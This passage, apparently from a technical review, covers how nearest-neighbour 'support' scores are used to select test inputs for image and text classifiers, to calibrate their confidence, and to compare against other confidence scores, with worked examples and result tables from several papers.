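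*DeepGD* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) searches for sets of inputs that are both uncertain and different from one another. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters candidate selections and keeps the best. The search becomes very slow on large test sets. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues cite a finding that on ImageNet it takes more than three times as long as RTS, a method that took 29 hours in their own tests.

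### Neighbours without labels

Nearest Neighbor Smoothing (NNS), which Bao, Sha and colleagues proposed in *In Defense of Simple Techniques for Neural Network Test Case Selection*, looks for neighbours among the other test inputs. Since these have no labels, it averages the network's softmax probabilities for them and mixes the result with the probabilities for the input itself:

p = α · p(input) + (1 − α) · p(average of the K neighbours)

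Bao and colleagues use K = 10 and α = 0.5, then apply a score such as DeepGini to p. For example, suppose the network misclassifies an image, giving it probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 for cat, dog and fox, while its ten neighbours average 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10. The mixture p is then 0.59, 0.355 and 0.055, and DeepGini rises from 0.04 to 0.52, which moves the image near the top of the ranking.

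NNS detects where the network's predictions differ on similar inputs, while support detects where its predictions differ from the labels of similar training examples. NNS works without access to the training data, but an input's score depends on which other inputs are in the test set.

The gains depended on where the latent vectors came from. On CIFAR-10, Bao and colleagues found that NNS raised APFD by an average of 1.4 points with the tested network's own vectors and 5.1 points with vectors from a separate network trained on images without labels. On SVHN, the collection of house numbers, the gain was 4.1 points with the tested network's own vectors and 0.8 with the separate network's.

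Their CIFAR-10 networks were only 66–70% accurate, which may have left more errors to find by checking neighbours. In DuFP's benchmark, which used more accurate networks, NNS had a lower APFD than plain margin on all six clean datasets, by 0.03 to 3.2 points.

### CAFD: support as one feature among several

CAFD does not have to choose between support and softmax scores, because it learns how to combine them. It uses logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Here the probability is that the network is wrong. The features are:

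- the predicted class, the logits, the softmax probabilities and DeepGini
- the support score for the predicted class
- ten numbers describing how often the network fails on images with similar content.

The last group comes from CLIP, a model from OpenAI that places images and phrases in a shared space, so that a photograph of a ski slope lies close to the word "snow". CAFD describes each image by its ten closest concepts. For each concept, it computes a Concept Failure Ratio, the share of that concept's training images that the network misclassifies. If 400 training images show snow and the network gets 20 of them wrong, the ratio for snow is 0.05.

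To save time, CAFD converts the tested network's latent vector into CLIP's space with a linear map fitted on the training set, instead of running CLIP on each test image. The concepts, like support, therefore depend on the test image only through its latent vector, but they also add information about which kinds of training image cause trouble.

These are some of the fault detection rates that Abbasishahkoo and colleagues report:

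| Test set | Share of images labelled | CAFD | DATIS | DeepGini | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| ImageNet | 1% | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| ImageNet | 10% | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

CAFD came first on every dataset at all six budgets tested, from 1% to 12%. The paper's headline improvements look larger than the differences in its table because they are shares of the gap between the other method's score and a perfect score of 1. On CIFAR-10 at 1%, labelling 100 images revealed 75 faults with CAFD and 68 with DATIS. The paper reports this as a 22% improvement, calculated as (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68). Over all 18 combinations of dataset and budget, CAFD's average lead over the next best method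 is about 5 percentage points.

That is still a consistent lead, but the 18 results are not fully independent. Each dataset has one network, and the images chosen at the 1% budget are also included in every larger budget.

It is unclear how much of the lead comes from the support score. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues found that the concept ratios and the support score had the largest weights in the logistic regression. However, the logits, probabilities and DeepGini carry much of the same information, so the regression can split the weight among them. Removing the support score and measuring the FDR again would test its contribution directly, but the paper doesn't report this.

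Giving the regression the support for every class, instead of only the predicted one, did not help. The paper attributes this to the values being largely the same from one input to the next. Another possible reason is that a weighted sum cannot reproduce the DATIS score. The strongest rival class changes from input to input, and a logistic regression can neither select the largest of several features nor divide one by another. Supplying the logarithm of the DATIS ratio as a single feature would avoid this limitation.

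### Where the comparisons disagree

Li and colleagues report that DATIS significantly outperformed 15 other methods on eight combinations of data and network. The *DATIS* repository lists two image and two text datasets, and includes corrupted versions and files of estimated faults.

Independent results are less favourable to DATIS. In CAFD's experiments, DATIS beat DeepGini at every budget on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it tied at the two smallest budgets and lost at the other four. On ImageNet it was behind by 0.01 at five budgets and tied at the sixth.

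Disagreements between the network and its neighbours may explain the pattern on CIFAR-100. In Kotelevskii and colleagues' experiment, a network and its neighbours disagreed on 250 of the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images (2.5%). If the figure was similar here, a budget of 100 images would consist entirely of disagreements, where the network is often wrong. A budget of 1,000 would include all 250 or so disagreements, and the rest would be images on which the network and its neighbours agreed.

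DuFP's benchmark is the broadest test. Li and colleagues compared 22 existing methods with DuFP on six datasets, each in a clean, a corrupted and a deliberately attacked version. They used only the first step of DATIS, because its second step does not produce a complete ranking. Its average rank over the 18 settings was 7.9, compared with 5.8 for margin and 1.2 for DuFP. The table gives APFD out of 100 for the clean and corrupted versions:

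| Dataset | Network accuracy | Clean: margin | Clean: DATIS | Clean: DuFP | Corrupted: margin | Corrupted: DATIS | Corrupted: DuFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92% | 83.9 | 81.5 | 87.5 | 54.7 | 53.8 | 55.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 77.2 | 75.7 | 78.8 | 70.1 | 70.0 | 72.5 |
| SVHN | 95% | 88.8 | 81.8 | 90.9 | 87.8 | 80.1 | 90.0 |
| ImageNet-100 | 89% | 87.0 | 85.9 | 87.4 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 86.6 |
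| AGNews | 93% | 85.0 | 81.2 | 86.3 | 73.0 | 66.6 | 74.8 |
| DBPedia | 99% | 90.8 | 95.7 | 95.6 | 80.5 | 77.7 | 81.8 |

The accuracies are for the clean data. The corruptions include noise, blur and weather effects for images, and typing errors and wrong autocompletions for text. APFD falls under corruption partly because more errors lower its highest possible value.

DATIS did better than margin in only one of these 12 comparisons, clean DBPedia, a set of encyclopaedia entries in 14 classes. The network misclassified about 680 of the 70,000 texts, and their average position in the ranking was about 3,000 with DATIS and about 6,400 with margin. DuFP did almost as well as DATIS, so the advantage probably comes from the training labels, which both methods use, rather than from the DATIS formula. With 560,000 training texts, most inputs have very close neighbours. The advantage disappeared on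 corrupted texts, presumably because corruption moves them away from those neighbours.

On the other five clean datasets, DuFP beat margin while DATIS lost to it. Both use the same kind of evidence, the labels of training examples in the network's latent space, so the weakness must lie in how DATIS turns that evidence into a score. One possible cause is ties. DuFP measures the distance to every class, so it can still rank inputs whose nearest neighbours all have the predicted label. Given the APFD of 81.8 on SVHN, up to a third of the errors there could have been in such a tie, compared with at most about 8% on clean DBPedia.

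Settings are another possible explanation. Li and colleagues ran the competing methods with the settings earlier papers recommended, but chose DuFP's settings using held-out data. DATIS might have done better with τ fitted to each network.

The comparison also depends on the measure. APFD covers the whole ranking, so poor ordering far down it lowers DATIS's score. Li and colleagues measured TRC at fixed budgets on clean data, using both steps of DATIS. DATIS again beat DuFP on DBPedia, but DuFP generally did better on the other datasets. CAFD's results cover only the top 12% of the ranking and count distinct faults, which should favour DATIS. But Abbasishahkoo and colleagues describe only the ratio when they explain DATIS, so their comparison may have left out the step for finding distinct faults.

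### Fine-tuned networks

In the MetaSel experiments, Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tested DATIS under different conditions. They took networks trained on ordinary images and fine-tuned them by continuing the training on a smaller set of corrupted images. They then selected test images with the same corruption and measured TRC. Across 23 networks with a medium level of corruption and four budgets from 1% to 10%, they recorded which of ten existing methods did best.

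DATIS was best in 27 of the 92 cases and NNS in 15, while DeepGini, margin and softmax confidence together were best in only 6. The method that was best most often, in 43 cases, trains five additional networks and counts how many disagree with the one under test. DATIS was best in 9 of the 16 cases on CIFAR-100 but only 1 of the 28 on handwritten digits. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues conclude that DATIS and NNS improve slightly on the softmax scores for some networks but perform about equally overall.

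MetaSel, the paper's own method, matched or beat the best of the other methods in all 92 cases, and it doesn't use neighbours. It is a small neural network that predicts a classifier's errors mainly by comparing the classifier's logits before and after fine-tuning. If the two versions' predictions for an image differ, the image probably lies where fine-tuning moved the boundary between classes, and errors are more likely there. This comparison is therefore worth considering before support if a team still has the original classifier.

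Fine-tuning also complicates the choice of reference set. The original training set is larger, but its images differ from the new ones. The fine-tuning set matches the new images but has fewer examples of each class, about 200 in the CIFAR-100 experiments.

The best method depends on the data, so the safest way to choose one is to test each method on the team's own held-out examples. The team ranks these examples by each score without using their labels, then uses the labels to calculate TRC at the budget it plans to use. Small differences in TRC are weak evidence that one method is better. With 5,000 held-out examples and a 1% budget, each method selects only 50 inputs, so a TRC of 0.60 could easily have been 0.53 or 0.67 by chance.

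### Using the new labels

Inputs chosen this way cannot be used to estimate the network's overall accuracy, which requires a separate random sample. If 70 of the 100 riskiest images turn out to be misclassified, the network may still be 95% accurate on the whole test set.

The newly labelled examples can join the reference set immediately, before any retraining. Suppose the classifier predicts "cat" for a group of white dogs that sits inside the cat cluster. Once one of them is labelled as a dog, the others have a neighbour that contradicts their prediction. Labelling in several small batches and recomputing the scores after each would take advantage of this. The classifier is wrong on far more of the added examples than on ordinary inputs, so support computed with them should be used only to rank inputs.

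Teams often want to retrain the network on the inputs they have labelled. Li and colleagues report that DATIS also beat the 15 other methods at choosing data for retraining, and Aghababaeyan and colleagues report better results from retraining on DeepGD's selections than on those of competing methods. DATIS and DeepGD both avoid near-duplicates, which may matter more for retraining than for finding errors, because a network learns less from many versions of one mistake than from the same number of different ones.

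Zhang and colleagues tested 15 selection methods for retraining, but did not test DATIS or any other support score. They compared training further on the selected inputs alone with training on those inputs plus the original training set. For networks that steer a simulated car from camera images, including the original data was better by about 2 percentage points on average. For networks that detect malicious Android apps, using only the selected inputs was better by about 1 point.

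Retraining did not always help. When a network trained on apps from 2017 was retrained with 50 to 200 selected apps from 2018 or 2019, its accuracy fell by about 1 to 5 points on average with every retraining method tested. The ranking of the selection methods also changed considerably with the budget. A team should therefore keep the old network until the new one has done better on labelled inputs not used for retraining. Those inputs should be a random sample, because testing only on risky inputs would miss any new errors on easy ones.

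## Turning support into a calibrated probability

Ranking predictions requires only the order of their support scores, but a rule such as "accept every prediction that is at least 95% likely to be right" needs probabilities. Raw support runs from 0 to 1 like a probability, but a score of 0.95 doesn't necessarily mean that the prediction is 95% likely to be right. Testing this requires labelled inputs that were not used in training.

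### Expected calibration error

The usual test is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts held-out inputs into bins by their score, finds the gap between mean score and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the inputs:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − mean score_b|

Here n_b is the number of inputs in bin b and N is the total. Suppose 1,000 held-out inputs fall into three bins by support:

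| Inputs | Mean support | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0.995 | 0.96 | 0.035 | 0.0245 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.0200 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.0050 |

The ECE is 0.0495, or about 5%.

That single figure doesn't show that support is too high in the first two bins and too low in the third, or how much of the error is due to chance. With only 100 inputs, an observed accuracy is typically off by about 0.05, so the third gap may be due to chance alone. Because ECE adds up absolute gaps, chance gaps in different bins never cancel, and even a perfectly calibrated score usually has an ECE above zero.

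The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Merging the second and third bins lowers it to 0.0395 without changing any score, because the excess in one partly offsets the shortfall in the other. The same offsetting can happen unseen inside one bin. *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks* (Xiong, Deng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that assigns 0.7 confidence to every prediction. Half the inputs lie far from other data and half lie close to it, and the network is right on 50% of the far inputs and 90% of the close ones. The overall accuracy is 70%, so the ECE is 0, although every confidence is off by 0.2. The paper's measure, PIECE, groups inputs by distance as well as confidence and gives 0.2.

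A score can also have a low ECE without separating correct predictions from incorrect ones, like the constant 0.9 described earlier. Horowitz and Gal (2026) therefore tuned the method in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* by log loss, the negative log-likelihood used to fit τ. Log loss is worth reporting with ECE because it gets worse both when probabilities are miscalibrated and when they are uninformative.

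### NED's results in image retrieval

Karpusha and colleagues tested NED's calibration on four image-retrieval datasets. The test classes were new to the network. For example, a network trained on some bird species had to recognise others. The reference set was a gallery of labelled images from the new classes, and NED both made the predictions and scored them.

In a second test, they applied 15 common types of corruption at five severity levels to the test images and left the gallery and T unchanged. The table gives ECE in per cent. The linear weights are Dudani's.

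| Dataset | Clean: NED | Clean: unweighted vote | Clean: linear weights | Corrupted: NED | Corrupted: unweighted vote | Corrupted: linear weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB-200) | 2.4 | 9.2 | 20.5 | 3.0 | 12.3 | 25.6 |
| Cars (CARS196) | 1.5 | 10.0 | 12.2 | 2.3 | 14.1 | 16.8 |
| Stanford Online Products | 2.2 | 24.4 | 5.2 | 2.9 | 27.3 | 10.5 |
| In-shop clothes | 0.3 | 32.5 | 17.8 | 0.9 | 34.4 | 20.6 |

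The three methods were about equally accurate on clean images. On the bird images, for instance, NED was right 74.9% of the time and the unweighted vote 73.8%. Nearly all of NED's advantage therefore came from better confidence values.

The corrupted images are a harder test because confidence has to fall along with accuracy. Corruption lowered NED's accuracy on the clothing images from 91.3% to 85.6%. Average confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so NED's average confidence must have dropped by at least 4.5 points. This happened without refitting, presumably because corruption moved images to places where the neighbours' labels were more mixed.

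NED's advantage over the unweighted vote depended on the loss used to train the network's latent space. With triplet loss, an older method that compares images three at a time, NED's ECE was 3.6% on the birds and 3.7% on the cars, compared with 4.4% and 3.8% for the unweighted vote. With two other losses, NED's ECE stayed between 2.2% and 3.0%, while the unweighted vote's ranged from 6.2% to 23.2%.

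### Why these results may not carry over

These experiments do not show that support is calibrated for an ordinary classifier's own predictions. An ordinary classifier has usually trained on its reference set, but the network in these experiments had not trained on the gallery.

NED's confidence is also the support for the class that the neighbours favour, whereas a team checking a classifier wants the support for the class that the output layer chose. Support that is well calibrated for the neighbours' class may still be poorly calibrated for the classifier's. Suppose a group of inputs all have a support of 0.6 for "dog" and 0.4 for "cat", and 60% of them are dogs. Support is then perfectly calibrated for NED's prediction, "dog". Suppose also that the classifier labels half of the group "cat", and that 70% of that half are cats, compared with 10% of the other half. The classifier's "cat"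 predictions then have a support of 0.4 but are right 70% of the time.

The comparison also covered only other kinds of neighbour vote. Metric learning has no output layer for the new classes, so the paper doesn't test against softmax confidence or temperature scaling, the low-compute alternatives for an ordinary classifier.

A kernel-weighted vote can be well calibrated on ordinary classes if the latent space suits it. In *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance*, Barbera, Perini and colleagues (2025) tested a kernel classifier that learns new latent vectors from held-out images. On CIFAR-10, one version had an ECE of 0.0045, close to the best method's 0.0037. But that classifier also makes its own predictions and does not use the network's latent space unchanged.

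### Where raw support goes wrong

When all 50 neighbours have the predicted label, the support is exactly 1. As a probability, 1 means the prediction cannot be wrong, and 50 labels are not enough evidence to conclude this. If 4% of the inputs in a region belonged to other classes, 50 independent labels from that region would still all agree 13% of the time. In the first bin above, 28 of the 700 predictions are wrong. If even one of those 28 has a support of exactly 1, the log loss for the whole test set is infinite.

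In the opposite case, the network predicts the true class but none of the K neighbours has that label. Support is then 0, and the log loss is again infinite. The small adjustment used when fitting τ keeps the loss finite but hardly changes the other scores, so a support of 0.80 that should be 0.70 stays near 0.80.

A τ fitted on training points worsens calibration because it tends to be too small for new inputs, which pushes support towards 0 and 1.

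### Mapping support to the chance of being right

The remedy is to learn from held-out inputs how often predictions at each level of support are correct. One option is a logistic map, which needs only two fitted numbers, a and b:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a · log(s / (1 − s)) + b

Here s is the support for the predicted class and p is the estimated probability that the prediction is right. Both sides use log odds, the logarithm of a value divided by one minus that value. A value of a below 1 pulls extreme scores towards the middle, and b shifts all of them up or down. Since 0 and 1 have infinite log odds, s must first be limited to a range such as 0.005 to 0.995.

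Fitting means choosing the a and b with the lowest log loss. If every input in the three bins has its bin's mean support, the best values are a = 0.59 and b = 0.03. The table compares this map with two others:

| Mean support | Accuracy | Logistic map of log odds | Logistic map of support | Isotonic map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
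| 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.45 |

With the first map, the ECE on these inputs falls from 0.0495 to below 0.001. The second map uses s instead of its log odds in the logistic formula. It raises the middle bin from 0.80 to 0.83 instead of lowering it to 0.70, and the ECE ends up at 0.053, slightly worse than with no map. The logistic curve cannot bend sharply enough near 1, where most of the inputs are.

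Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to a classifier's scores, can make the probabilities worse in practice too. When Barbera and colleagues applied it to a network's outputs on CIFAR-100, it raised the log loss from 1.50 to 1.62, while temperature scaling lowered it to 1.28.

An isotonic map avoids having to choose a curve. It is the step function that best fits the outcomes while never decreasing as support rises. Accuracy already rises with support in the three bins, so the isotonic map returns the three accuracies. If the middle bin's accuracy were 0.40, below the 0.45 of the lowest bin, the map would pool the two and give both (80 + 45) / 300 = 0.42. The isotonic map needs more data than the logistic map because each step is estimated only from the inputs near it. It also loses some of the ranking, since pooled inputs get the same probability. With a few hundred held-out inputs,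 the logistic map of log odds is the safer choice, and with several thousand it is worth trying both.

The isotonic map's ECE of 0 on these bins is no evidence that it works, because it was fitted to the same 1,000 inputs. A fair test needs labelled inputs that were not used for fitting. The map must also be refitted after any change to K, τ, the layer or the network. Because it uses only support, it gives the same probability to two inputs with equal support even if one is far from all the training data.

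### Lowering confidence far from the training data

Instead of building a probability from support, several methods keep the network's own probabilities and use the neighbours to correct them. Temperature scaling uses one number for every input, whether familiar or isolated. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, replace that number with one that grows with distance. Their method, density-aware calibration or DAC, uses distances but not the neighbours' labels. It divides the logits by

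S = w₀ + w₁s₁ + … + w_L s_L

where s₁ to s_L are the distances to the Kth nearest training example in L different layers, after normalising the vectors. DAC learns the weights w by minimising the squared error of the probabilities on held-out inputs. The weights on the distances cannot be negative, so a greater distance never raises confidence. Dividing all the logits by one positive number also leaves the predicted class unchanged.

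The earlier photograph has logits 1.79, 1.10 and 0. If DAC uses one layer with S = 2s₁, then at a distance of 0.5, S is 1 and the confidence in "cat" stays at 0.60. At a distance of 1, S is 2 and the confidence drops to 0.47. A standard method such as temperature scaling then makes the final adjustment.

Tomani and colleagues combined DAC with five standard calibration methods on 12 pairings of network and dataset. They averaged ECE over clean images and five severities of corruption. DAC lowered this average in 59 of the 60 combinations and raised it from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, adding DAC to temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 11.5% to 6.5%. For one trained on ImageNet, adding it to a variant of temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 6.3% to 3.9%.

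Most of the gain came from heavily corrupted images, with little change on clean ones, so DAC should help little when new inputs closely resemble the training data. DAC also doesn't account for disagreement among the neighbours' labels. If an input is close to equal numbers of cats and dogs, its distances are small, so DAC leaves a high softmax confidence high.

### Correcting confidence by proximity

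Xiong and colleagues found that isolation affects calibration even on ordinary ImageNet pictures. For each of 504 networks, they matched pictures from the most isolated fifth with pictures from the least isolated fifth by confidence. Equal confidence should mean equal accuracy, but the two groups' accuracies differed significantly in over 80% of the networks. The networks were generally overconfident on the isolated pictures, and temperature scaling did not noticeably reduce the difference.

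Their correction, ProCal, also uses distances without labels. It finds an input's ten nearest neighbours in the penultimate layer, takes their mean distance and defines proximity as exp(−mean distance). The neighbours come from a held-out set, so new inputs aren't compared with examples the network has already fitted. ProCal, which has two versions, then estimates the probability that a prediction is right from the prediction's confidence and the input's proximity.

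The first version estimates how common each combination of confidence and proximity is among right and wrong predictions, then applies Bayes' rule. Suppose 90% of predictions are right, and one combination is four times as common among wrong predictions as among right ones. The corrected probability is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 4) = 0.69.

The second version sorts held-out inputs into a grid by confidence and proximity, then shifts each confidence by half the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in its cell. If a cell has a mean confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.60, a confidence of 0.82 becomes 0.72. Shifting by only half the gap limits the error when a cell contains few inputs and its accuracy is unreliable.

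On iNaturalist 2021, a collection of wildlife photographs with many rare classes, ProCal lowered the ECE of the softmax confidence from 4.85% to 0.78%. Temperature scaling, which doesn't use neighbours, achieved much of that improvement alone, lowering the ECE to 2.03%. Adding ProCal to temperature scaling gave 0.70%. On questions from Yahoo Answers, temperature scaling alone had an ECE of 0.50%, and ProCal lowered it only to 0.42%.

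PIECE on the same questions fell from 2.22% to 1.34%, so ProCal mainly corrected errors that cancel out in ECE. PIECE favours ProCal, though, because both use the same definition of proximity. ProCal also made isotonic regression worse on the Yahoo questions, raising its ECE from 0.64% to 0.84%.

### Using distances and labels together

Neither DAC nor ProCal makes use of what support measures. Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, combine distances with labels. Their method, kNN-UE, multiplies all of an input's logits by

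W = α · (average of exp(−d_k / τ)) + λ · (S/K + b)

Here d_k is the distance to the kth neighbour, and S is how many of the K neighbours have the predicted label, so S/K is support without distance weights. The first term falls as the example becomes more isolated, and the second falls as more of the neighbours' labels conflict with the prediction. The method fits α, τ, λ and b on held-out data. A smaller W brings the probabilities closer together.

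Suppose α = 0.5, λ = 0.5 and b = 0.1, and the average in the first term is 0.8 for near neighbours and almost 0 for far ones. The photograph with a softmax confidence of 0.60 then gets these confidences:

| | All neighbours are cats | No neighbour is a cat |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Far | 0.49 | 0.35 |

Distant neighbours therefore lower the confidence even when they are unanimous, which is the case that support alone can miss.

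Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on three language tasks with K = 32 and repeated each experiment five times. They also ran it without the label term to measure how much the labels help. For each task, the first row below uses test data from the same source as the training data, and the other rows use data from different sources. The figures are ECE in per cent.

| Test data | Softmax | Temperature scaling | DAC | kNN-UE without labels | kNN-UE |
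|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: film reviews | 4.42 | 4.10 | 1.51 | 1.33 | 0.95 |
| Sentiment: restaurant reviews | 4.69 | 5.10 | 2.35 | 2.23 | 1.45 |
| Does one sentence imply another: MNLI | 8.36 | 2.73 | 1.42 | 1.28 | 1.41 |
| Does one sentence imply another: SNLI | 9.77 | 3.92 | 2.27 | 2.12 | 1.80 |
| Finding names: broadcast news | 7.79 | 5.34 | 1.62 | 3.37 | 1.78 |
| Finding names: newswire | 17.05 | 12.76 | 7.91 | 8.78 | 7.50 |
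| Finding names: telephone calls | 21.20 | 19.69 | 14.42 | 14.61 | 14.15 |

The label term lowered the ECE in six of the seven rows. On MNLI the ECE rose, but by less than the variation between runs. On the restaurant reviews, the label term reduced the average confidence of wrong predictions from 0.82 to 0.72, but that of correct predictions only from 0.95 to 0.93. This is the most direct evidence here that neighbours' labels improve calibration beyond what distances achieve. But on telephone calls the ECE was still 14%, so no method in the table gave usable probabilities there.

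DAC might have done better with fewer layers. Hashimoto and colleagues gave it every hidden layer of the language model, whereas Tomani and colleagues used selected layers and warned that using all of them can cause overfitting. The extra layers also made DAC slow. It took 785 seconds on the MNLI test set, compared with 9.1 seconds for kNN-UE and 8.4 seconds for the network alone.

When the task is finding names in text, kNN-UE has to search for the neighbours of every word, which doubled the running time. Three shortcuts together removed most of the extra time, but on broadcast news the search then returned only 0.02% of the true nearest neighbours. Even so, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose only from 1.78% to 2.14%. Many training words are probably interchangeable as neighbours, so a fast approximate search may be good enough even when it misses the nearest ones.

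### Using neighbours during training

The methods so far need a neighbour search for every new input. Horowitz and Gal's NeSCal uses neighbours only during training. Partway through, it links each training example to its ten nearest neighbours by cosine distance. It then adds a penalty to the usual loss when linked examples get different probabilities. The penalty does not use the neighbours' labels.

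The size of the penalty depends on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far two sets of probabilities lie from their average. It is 0 if the sets are equal and 1 if each gives a different class probability 1. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on one example and 0.5 and 0.5 on its neighbour, the divergence is 0.15.

Making the confidences of neighbouring inputs agree removes some errors, but not those the neighbours share. Suppose predictions for two neighbouring inputs each have an 80% chance of being right. If the network's confidences are 0.9 and 0.7, moving both to their average corrects them. If they are 0.95 and 0.85, the average is 0.9, which is still too high. Horowitz and Gal therefore also tested NeSCal with temperature scaling, which can lower all the confidences at once.

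NeSCal had a lower log loss than ordinary training in all 11 experiments on images, tables and text. After temperature scaling, it had the lowest log loss of eight training methods in seven of the eight image and table experiments. Linking examples at random instead of by distance gave a higher log loss in all three experiments that included this comparison, so the choice of neighbours mattered.

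The effect on ECE was much weaker. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, NeSCal reduced it from 5.90% to 3.95%, but label smoothing, a simple training method that discourages extreme probabilities, reached 1.39%. After temperature scaling, ordinary training had an ECE of 1.61% and NeSCal 1.63%. NeSCal's lower log loss there probably reflects better predictions, since accuracy rose from 75.3% to 77.2%. NeSCal is therefore more an option for a team about to train a network anyway than a way to repair calibration. It also doesn't measure how far new inputs are from the training examples, so it cannot flag an isolated one.

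Barbera and colleagues propose LoCal Nets, a method that works on an already trained network and uses both distances and labels. A small additional network learns new latent vectors and logits from held-out data. Its loss compares the new probabilities with the kernel-weighted share of each class among the neighbours, so the training target is a score much like NED. The method does not need to search for neighbours when it processes new inputs.

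On all three datasets tested, LoCal Nets had the smallest average gap between the predicted probabilities and the class shares among nearby examples, which is the gap the method is trained to reduce. Dirichlet calibration, which adjusts the network's output probabilities without using neighbours, had a lower ordinary ECE than LoCal Nets on two of the three datasets.

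## Comparing support with other confidence scores

Support is one of several confidence scores computed from stored latent vectors and labels. Others compare the distances to different classes or count votes at several layers, and some use a second model to assess the evidence. The alternative to all of these is softmax confidence, which the network produces without extra computation. The scores can be compared by how well each one separates right predictions from wrong ones.

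### AUROC and the risk-coverage curve

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Earlier sections used this measure without naming it.

Suppose a score ranks five predictions from most to least trusted, and they turn out to be right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Pairing each right prediction with each wrong one gives six pairs. Only one pair is in the wrong order, because the wrong prediction in third place ranks above the right one in fourth. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83.

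A risk-coverage curve shows what happens if a team accepts only the most trusted predictions. Coverage is the share of predictions that the team accepts, and risk is the share of those that are wrong:

| Predictions accepted | Coverage | Errors among them | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 60% | 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 80% | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 100% | 2 | 0.40 |

The average of the five risks, 0.197, is the area under the curve, or AURC. Lower is better, but even a perfect ranking would score 0.13 here, because accepting every prediction includes both errors. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, subtract this best possible value, leaving an excess of 0.067 here. This makes networks with different accuracies easier to compare.

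AUROC weights every pair equally. A team that plans to accept 80% of predictions should also look at the risk at 80% coverage, since two scores with the same AUROC can differ there.

### Votes weighted by unsquared distance

Mandelbaum and Weinshall's score, mentioned earlier, is NED with unsquared distances and no bandwidth:

score = Σᵢ exp(−‖z − zᵢ‖) · 1[yᵢ = c] / Σᵢ exp(−‖z − zᵢ‖)

In the worked example with five neighbours, this score is 0.47 for "cat", compared with 0.61 for NED. Adding 10 to every squared distance leaves NED unchanged but lowers this score to 0.42, close to the unweighted vote of 0.40. The nearest and farthest neighbours are then at distances of 3.19 and 3.41, so their weights are almost equal. The score therefore approaches the unweighted vote when an example is far from all its neighbours, but it is still 1 if they all have the same label.

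Mandelbaum and Weinshall tested the score on three image datasets and three kinds of training. Distance training adds the loss term described earlier, which pulls examples of a class together. Adversarial training adds images altered slightly to mislead the network. Each cell gives the AUROC of softmax confidence, then that of the neighbour score:

| Training | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
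| Ordinary | 0.828, 0.789 | 0.804, 0.798 | 0.904, 0.916 |
| Distance | 0.834, 0.853 | 0.775, 0.824 | 0.896, 0.925 |
| Adversarial | 0.844, 0.843 | 0.812, 0.863 | 0.909, 0.925 |

The neighbour score did best in five of six comparisons after special training. With ordinary training, it did best only on SVHN, where it tied with entropy. The results with ordinary training matter most to a team that receives a finished network, since the other two training methods require training a new one, and adversarial training can double the training time.

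### The trust score and its extension

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, compare distances instead of counting votes:

trust score = distance to the nearest example of any other class / distance to the nearest example of the predicted class

A trust score above 1 means the predicted class is closer. In the worked example, the nearest dog is at a squared distance of 0.5 and the nearest cat at 0.2, so the score for "cat" is √0.5 / √0.2 = 1.58.

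The trust score can rank inputs whose K nearest neighbours all have the predicted label, because it uses the distance to the nearest other class, however far away that is. As an input moves away from all the training data, the ratio of the two distances approaches 1. Adding 10 to the squared distances in the example lowers the score from 1.58 to 1.01. However, an input close to two classes can also score near 1, so the score does not distinguish conflict from isolation.

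The ratio depends on only two training examples, so a single stray example can change it greatly. Jiang and colleagues therefore first discard a fixed share of each class, removing the examples farthest from their tenth nearest neighbour in that class. This filtering and the search in every class require extra computation.

The trust score also has a proven guarantee. If the class that is clearly closer is also the more probable one, then with enough data a high trust score means that the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low score means that it disagrees. A prediction with a high score can still be wrong, because even the best possible classifier makes errors where classes overlap.

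Jiang and colleagues tested the trust score with neural networks, random forests and logistic regression on five small tabular datasets, where it identified right and wrong predictions better than the models' own confidence. On handwritten digits, its advantage shrank as they trained the network to higher accuracy. On larger image datasets it offered little or no improvement, and they describe the result on CIFAR-100 as essentially negative.

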